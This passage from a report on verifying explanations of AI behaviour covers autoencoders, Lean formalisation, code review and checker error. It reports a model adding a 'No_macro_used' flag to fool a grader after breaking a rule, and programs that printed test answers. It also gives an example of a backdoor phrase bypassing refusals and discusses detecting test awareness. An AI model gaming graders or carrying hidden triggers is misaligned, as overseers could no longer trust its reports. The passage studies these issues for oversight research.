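Kirchner and colleagues' game requires the right answer to every training problem, because the answer determines which solutions are rewarded. They hope that a verifier trained on many subjects would also work on subjects without known answers, but they used a single set of school maths problems and did not test this. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers what a guarantee for a trained verifier could cover. The guarantee should cover any reasoning a prover might write, since a verifier that handles only familiar reasoning is easy to mislead. But the paper still assumes that new problems come from the same source as the training problems, so the guarantee would not carry over from school maths to explanations of a language model's behaviour.

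Developers could instead train on explanations they already know to be true or false. Khan and colleagues' networks provide some, and Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE provides tens of thousands of claims with measured outcomes. A helpful prover could argue for claims that experiments confirmed, and a sneaky prover could argue for claims that experiments refuted. None of these studies has tested such a game.

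If an experiment can settle a claim, the person checking it can run the experiment and needs a trained verifier only to save time or money. A trained verifier would be most valuable for questions without a clean experiment, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. But nobody can count how many false explanations the verifier accepts on those questions, a difficulty that does not arise in mathematics.

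Researchers can partly solve this problem by giving a model a hidden quirk, so they know the true explanation in advance. But success on planted quirks may not carry over either. It did not for the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

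## What cannot be said in a program or a list of predictions?

A program that matches a model's behaviour perfectly can still be too long to read, or not show what the behaviour is for. Other behaviour depends on concepts, such as sarcasm, that nobody knows how to define in code. Prose often seems to handle these cases only because it leaves the reader to work out the difficult parts.

### Behaviour that is mostly exceptions

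Suppose a helper has to explain how a model translates English idioms into French. Each idiom needs its own rule, because knowing that the model turns "kick the bucket" into "casser sa pipe" doesn't help anyone predict what it does with "spill the beans". Suppose also that there are 10,000 idioms, and that the second most common appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. (Word frequencies follow roughly this pattern.) A program with rules for the r most common idioms then covers this share of the idioms in a new text:

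(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

| Rules in the program | Share of idioms covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

The tenth rule adds about one percentage point of coverage, and the thousandth adds about a hundredth of a point. Ten rules are easy to read but miss 70% of the cases. The full program covers every case, and a checker can still run it against the model, but reading it is like reading a dictionary. A list of predictions is no shorter, since each prediction covers one idiom.

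A helper writing prose could say that the model replaces each idiom with its usual French equivalent. That sentence can be short because the reader already knows the equivalents, but it leaves out which idioms the model gets wrong. Some parts of real models may also be hard to capture in short programs. Hayes and colleagues attribute their programs' poor fit to the complexity of BERT's attention patterns.

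### Concepts that code cannot define

Now suppose a model replies to sarcastic messages with a joke. "Great, another meeting" is sarcastic from most people and sincere from a few, so no list of words will identify the right messages. The helper can instead write a program that puts a question to a language model:

```
def model_jokes(message):
    return ask("Is this message sarcastic?", message) == "yes"
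```

The checker can still run this program and count its mistakes, and the question is in plain English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a procedure of this kind to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had their natural-language autoencoder describe the activation at each one. A grader model then judged whether each description referred to an evaluation, and a response was flagged if at least one did. The hard part was getting the grader to distinguish descriptions that mention a test from those that only describe a task that looks like one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

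The procedure flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The procedure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In those two cases, the grader had probably answered its question correctly, but the researchers wanted to know something slightly different.

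Asking a question many times also raises the chance of at least one wrong answer. If the grader had a 3% false-positive rate on each description, and its errors were independent, it would flag 78% of ordinary sessions with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). It flagged only 4%, so its false-positive rate on ordinary text must be much lower than 3%.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has explained how the grader reaches its answers. If the grader and the target misidentify sarcasm in the same way, the program will fit the target well but mislead the checker about why the target behaves as it does. In the extreme case, the program could get its output from a copy of the target, which would match almost perfectly but explain nothing. The questions put to the grader are useful only if they are simpler than the behaviour they explain and people can check a sample of the answers.

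### What the behaviour is for

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shorthand commands that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to True. An auditor could have a program that correctly predicts both actions and still not know whether the model added the variable to fool the grader. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model added it for that purpose.

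Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar puzzle with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it to use a code tool for a calculation whose answer is 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The rule "Claude gives the right answer whatever the tool returns" predicts this behaviour but leaves open whether Claude was hiding something. The descriptions, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model, suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then returned to that answer. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the point where Claude wrote its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

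Claims about purpose imply some predictions. If the variable was meant for a grader, the model should leave it out when it has no reason to expect a grader. But there is no clean edit for testing the claim, just as there is none for testing whether a model recognised a safety test.

### Behaviour that no explanation predicts

A model might name the heroine of a story Sarah and then, after a trivial change to the prompt, name her Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filtered such cases out of their tests and do not expect anyone to predict them from a property that a reader could currently describe. A program could report that the model chooses Sarah for 60% of similar prompts, which might be accurate overall but help little with any particular prompt.

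A behaviour that looks meaningful can be unstable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one. But the result changed with small details of the prompt and even with tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the model, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude. The rule "gives even numbers when they are rewarded" therefore held in only some setups.

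Prose does no better here than a program or a list of predictions. A writer can come up with a reason for each answer afterwards, but a checker who asks for predictions will at least discover that those reasons don't predict the answers.

### From an informal claim to a formal one

To test the claim that parameter names misled Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues had to replace it with a narrower one, that renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. The narrower claim could be true even if the original were false, because the names a and b might have made Gemma more careful by looking like algebra. The results for other pairs of names make this unlikely, but the narrower claim does not cover those pairs. Somebody still has to judge whether the testable claim matches the meaning of the original.

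Mathematicians now face this problem on a large scale. In 2026, AI systems produced many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The person relying on such a proof doesn't have to follow it, but does have to understand the statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

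```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This means that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless in one respect, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse. For example, if the statement covered only values of n that are multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof of that case, which Fermat could already prove.

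Some statements are also far too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom Math used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the real group would presumably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

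Sometimes the formal statement differs from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Writing a claim formally also forces people to spell out what they normally leave unsaid. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a short proof he once published without mentioning one step, because it was "so painfully obviously true". The step is that a computer can combine some simple operations quickly, which is very complicated to prove in Lean. Formalising the proof also exposed a real gap, because the argument needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, which fails for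 some short inputs. For example, it is 9/8 when k = 2 and n = 3.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple conditions. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than cn for any such c, and supplied a Lean proof.

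In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, found that the Lean code correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. He also calculated how large an input must be before the algorithm saves any time. On inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes everything that could fit in a computer's memory, it tries every possibility. The paper does not give this number. A reader could therefore understand the formal statement correctly and still be wrong about what it means in practice.

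Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), they aimed for simplicity instead of the best bounds, which resembles the legibility tax. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof himself but already regarded the hypothesis as refuted, and he recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand why. A month later, Cook reported another simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

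Mathematicians kept working on the proof after the computer had checked it because they wanted to know why the result was true. People who check a proof by hand can also finish without knowing why the result is true. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes how Fortnow, as a student in 1985, spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

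This supports accepting an opaque program first and looking for a readable account afterwards, but the readable account still needs its own check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. When asked to turn the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the code might have trusted the faulty written proof.

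They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one step, the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives, while the Lean proof requires five. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code cannot verify it. Similarly, when a helper supplies a program with a prose summary, testing the program doesn't test the summary, which is the part most people will read.

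### Descriptions that a model turns back into numbers

Natural-language autoencoders keep the expressive power of prose and add a mechanical test. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, describes an activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. In the main training, the researchers put each new activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and the verbalizer describes it in up to about 500 tokens.

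The score compares the average squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations / error of the average guess)

If the two errors are 30 and 100, the score is 0.7. After the head start, the score is about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training roughly doubles it.

This score doesn't require the text to make sense. When the researchers skipped the head start, some autoencoders produced gibberish while their scores rose. The researchers also checked the readable descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. Scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

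The test still evaluates the description as a whole and provides little information about any one sentence. On average, deleting a true claim lowered the score more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

A follow-up study, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, shows how false an autoencoder's explanations can be and still score well. The study trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and altered the guesses that Claude wrote for the head start. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The later training soon removed this sentence, which took up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, Claude wrote deliberately false guesses. That autoencoder scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible.

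One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained to describe only the end of the text scored 0.67. The normal version was not much more truthful, since the share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better, with 64% of its claims about general themes judged plausible, but only 24% of its claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and for claims that recur across several tokens.

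A more specific test is to edit one claim in the description and see whether the target's behaviour changes, as the researchers did when they swapped "rabbit" for "mouse". When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the experiment with odd and even numbers, Claude gave odd numbers more often, which is evidence that this part of the description was right.

Prose may also have limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger in words, even when other methods can find it in the model's activations.

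### Programs written for another model to read

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to make accurate programs easier for a language model to read. The programs predict a number from a table of data and can print summaries of themselves. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote them, looking for versions that predicted accurately and whose summaries let GPT-4o answer questions about the program.

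In a simple test, a program might print y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. GPT-4o receives only this text and must calculate what the program predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 5.97). Other questions ask which input matters most, or what input would give a certain output. GPT-4o got a question about finding an input for a certain output wrong, although the equation contained everything it needed.

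Accuracy and readability conflicted in existing methods. The researchers ranked all the programs by accuracy on 65 datasets, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. TabPFN, a neural network, ranked 0.16, but GPT-4o correctly answered only 17% of the questions about it. GPT-4o correctly answered 66 to 69% of the questions about the most readable existing methods, but those methods ranked between 0.60 and 0.82. HingeEBM, one of the new programs, ranked 0.19, almost matching TabPFN, and GPT-4o correctly answered 71% of the questions about it.

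HingeEBM achieves this partly by printing a simpler equation than the one it uses. Eight of the ten programs the researchers examined closely had a display designed separately from the predictor. This is a reasonable way to write a summary, but a reader who works from the display may reach a different prediction from the program's. The questions test for such mismatches only on artificial data from known formulas, whereas the accuracy ranking comes from the 65 datasets. The results therefore don't show how faithful the simple equation is on data like those.

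Some of the programs also just printed the answers to the test questions. Singh and colleagues detected this using 157 held-out questions, on which those programs did much worse.

The summaries helped AI agents analyse data. Four agents used the new programs on 13 datasets, and a judge model scored their work against analyses by human experts. Average scores rose by 8% for the strongest agent and by 73% for the one that gained most. On mortgage data, for example, the printed equation helped agents notice a small effect of gender on lending. Singh and colleagues did not test the summaries on people, and say it is unclear how well their scores reflect what a person would find readable.

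## What does the checking cost?

Testing an explanation usually costs between a few cents and a few dollars, but more if the checker needs to rule out very rare failures. Reading a program or a formal statement takes a skilled person's time, and skilled people still miss errors. Checking also does harm when the checker accepts a false explanation or rejects a true one.

### Running the test

Hayes and colleagues spent $150 on 1,664 attention-head programs, about nine cents each. That covered writing fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, but not every test of them. Putting a program into a running model took enough resources that the researchers tried it only on the heads with the best matches.

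An investigation by CHIVE, the system that looks for the causes of surprising behaviour, costs $1–2 at Claude Opus prices and includes 5 to 15 experiments, or roughly 7 to 40 cents per experiment. Each investigation produces at most four claims, and about 70% of claims are filtered out, so each claim in the final test about Gemma cost at least about 85 cents. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper investigator, Qwen3.5-397B, produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price. The measured results are just as valid because they come from the target's new answers, not the investigator's opinion. A stronger investigator can still find more interesting behaviours and try more hypotheses.

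The total bill depends on how many tests the checker needs. Suppose an explanation makes wrong predictions at a rate of ε on randomly chosen cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with 95% confidence, the checker needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

The last column of the table assumes a price of one cent per test.

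| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $0.29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $2.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | $30,000 |

Allowing for one failure raises these numbers. Ruling out a failure rate of 1%, for example, then takes 473 tests instead of 299. If a person spends a minute judging each result, 3 million tests take about 50,000 hours. Even after that many tests, a model that answers 100 million questions a day could still fail almost 100 times a day.

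### Failures that random tests miss

Random tests estimate how often an explanation fails on the kind of case the checker draws. Someone who knows what triggers a failure can cause it every time, however rare the trigger is in ordinary use. Suppose a helper writes this program to explain when a model refuses a request:

```
def model_refuses(message):
    if "harbour-7731" in message:
        return False
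    return asks_for_weapon(message)
```

A checker could sample millions of ordinary messages without finding one that contains "harbour-7731". Someone reading the explanation notices the exception at once, because a line that almost never runs is as visible as any other. The reader can then run a few tests, sending the model requests for a weapon that include the phrase. If the model complies, the explanation was right and the model has a back door.

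Reading the code does not reveal an exception that the helper left out, so the reader does not know which phrase to try. Reading offers more protection when people will use the program itself, as they would a simulator, because any trigger then has to be somewhere in the code.

The checker can also use the code to decide which tests to run. If a program has 12 branches, the checker can choose at least one case for each, along with values just above and below every threshold. A random sample might miss some of those branches.

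### How well people read code

No study here measured how well people review programs that explain AI models. The closest evidence comes from code review, in which programmers examine each other's changes before accepting them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, from before AI wrote much of the code, in which reviewers missed bugs in the changes they approved in 54% of reviews.

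In an experiment at Microsoft, 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*). The researchers varied only the author's stated job title and whether the author was said to have used AI. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it supposedly came from a senior author. The AI label made no detectable difference, though the researchers didn't check whether everyone had noticed it. The results show that irrelevant information affects reviewers, but they don't show how often reviewers miss errors, because the researchers reported ratings and numbers of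 comments rather than the share of bugs found.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but whether a revision was labelled as human or AI had no clear effect. This is a bad sign for long explanatory programs, because a helper may be able to get a wrong program accepted by making it complicated.

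In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), students and professionals chose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. Participants favoured fixes that made clear how they removed the flaw. Some switched to a fix when the researchers falsely said that a person had written it. Both fixes for each flaw passed the relevant tests and a manual review, so the experiment measured preferences, not the ability to spot a bad fix. Participants also answered eight simple questions to test their attention, such as the name of a newly added method. Of the 119 people who let the researchers use their answers, 26 got at least five wrong, but none of the 14 professionals did.

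Reviewers can spend longer on code without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex passages, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not record who found them.

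Programmers give mixed accounts of how carefully they check AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones, and 44% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. But *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey in which only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99% said they had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who accepted code because it looked right reported such bugs more often.

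Reviewers may be paying less attention as the amount of code grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines. The decline occurred in changes with and without signs of AI use, so AI-written code may not be the direct cause. Fewer comments could also mean there was less to correct.

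One company's records give some support to that more hopeful reading. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after another change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not especially with repairs. The comparison leaves out fixes by anyone other than the original author and bugs that nobody has found.

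### How well people read formal statements

Experts also make mistakes in the formal statements that computer-checked proofs depend on. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, measured how often this happens. Over ten months, they wrote the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand, choosing mostly statements that they expected to be easy to express. Team members with experience of Lean then reviewed each statement in depth, looking for missing assumptions and mistakes in special cases.

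The researchers then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors that remained after the experts' work. The AI systems found mistakes in 11 of the 50 Lean statements (22%). In seven more cases, the Lean statement was fine but the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gives an upper limit on a quantity that is always greater than 0. The limit depends on the logarithm of a number ℓ, and when ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and so is the limit.

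The researchers corrected the mistakes before publishing, and by October 2026 nobody had found any more. AI can therefore reduce the work of reading as well as add to it. People still reviewed every finding, but this is much easier than searching for errors because each finding refers to a particular line.

Statements need more correction than proofs. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a collection of results from theoretical computer science, experts revised 31% of the formal theorem statements and 15% of the formal proofs. One likely reason is that Lean automatically rejects a broken proof but accepts any statement that follows its grammar. Several readers can still miss a wrong statement. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports at least three cases in which most human auditors accepted a Lean statement that did not match the original. Later checks in Lean revealed the mismatches.

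*EconCSLib* (2026), a project that puts economics papers into Lean, calls this comparison the main bottleneck. Its review page places the paper's statement beside the Lean version and adds a translation of the Lean back into ordinary notation. The AI that writes this translation does not see the paper, so it can't copy the paper's statement. A reader can then compare two statements in familiar notation, though an error in the translation could hide an error in the Lean.

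### When the checker makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues model the verifier as a person with limited time who sometimes gets a check wrong, whereas most calculations about verifiers assume no errors. In their model, the proposer can be arbitrarily powerful and may adapt its answers to everything the verifier has asked.

Three probabilities describe a single check:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check correctly.
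- *c* is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest proposer gives an adequate answer.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. Its chance of passing one check is then 1 − c(1 − q), and its chance of passing n checks is at most

[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

A true claim is sure to pass a check if the answer is adequate and the person makes no mistake. Its chance of passing all n checks is therefore at least

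(a × c)ⁿ

Both numbers shrink as n grows, so the person's mistakes create a conflict between soundness and completeness, just as the proposer's do. Suppose a correct check catches a false claim half the time, the person is right 90% of the time, and the proposer always answers adequately. After five checks, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, but a true one is guaranteed only a 59% chance. The person's effort also matters, because doing more checks in the same hour leaves less time for each.

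How many checks are enough depends on how likely each one is to find an error. Suppose the conference schedule has 20 requirements and violates one of them. An organiser who checks k different requirements has a k/20 chance of finding the violation, so a 95% chance takes 19 checks. Checking all 20 would make finding it certain, so sampling saves only one check.

The organiser's own mistakes make this worse. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90% of the time. Checking it would take 332 questions if each were about a requirement picked at random, with repeats possible, and 1,663 if four-fifths of the questions followed the conversation instead. In both cases, the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero.

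Freivalds' test, which checks a matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, is far more efficient. Suppose a helper multiplies two small matrices and gets one entry wrong:

```
A = 1 2     B = 2 0     claimed C =  4  4     correct C =  4  4
    3 4         1 2                 10  9                 10  8
```

If the random list is (1, 1), multiplying it by B gives (2, 3), and multiplying that by A gives (8, 18). The claimed C gives (8, 19), so the test exposes the error. If the list is (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10), so the test misses the error. The wrong entry is in the second column of C, so the test catches it whenever the second number in the list is 1, which is half the time.

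If a row has several wrong entries, their errors could cancel out for some lists. But changing the number that multiplies one wrong entry from 0 to 1 changes the row's total error, so the errors can cancel out for at most one of the two values. The test therefore catches any wrong product at least half the time.

This holds for matrices of any size. Suppose a product has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and one entry is wrong. A checker who recalculated individual entries would need to do 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Five rounds of Freivalds' test miss an error at most 1 time in 32, which is slightly better, and take roughly 15 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the whole product.

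Zhang and colleagues also compare five rounds with a full recalculation by a fallible person who has an exact calculator. They use 20-by-20 matrices and aim to accept at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of correct ones.

| How the person checks the product | False products accepted, at most | Correct products accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Full recalculation | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% |
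| Full recalculation, if it is half as demanding | 3.4% | 96.6% |

The full recalculation would catch every error if the person made no mistakes, but it misses the first target because one mistake can let a wrong product through. Four rounds of Freivalds' test would accept too many wrong products, and six would reject too many correct ones. These figures depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about how demanding each task is. Under the different assumption in the last row, the full recalculation is the better choice.

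Nobody has measured these probabilities in people. The paper's simulations used language models in both roles. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the correct answers to 198 science questions and instructions to defend wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the wrong answers, and 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku judged the arguments without following a fixed set of checks, so these results are weak evidence of how reliably a person would carry out Freivalds' test or compare entries in a schedule.

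The two examples still suggest that an explanation's format should make a mistake affect many tests. A conflict in a schedule affects one requirement, and only a check of that requirement will find it. A wrong entry in a matrix affects at least half of all possible tests. Explanatory programs differ in the same way. If a program has a separate rule for each of 10,000 idioms, a mistake in one rule appears only when a test includes that idiom. If a chess simulator moves knights incorrectly, its output will differ from real chess in almost any match.

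A good format makes any error show up in many places, so a few tests are likely to find it. Programs built from a few shared rules come closer to this than long lists of special cases. But a helper can still add an exception that affects only one input, and banning exceptions would sometimes rule out the correct program, as it would have for the steel beam.
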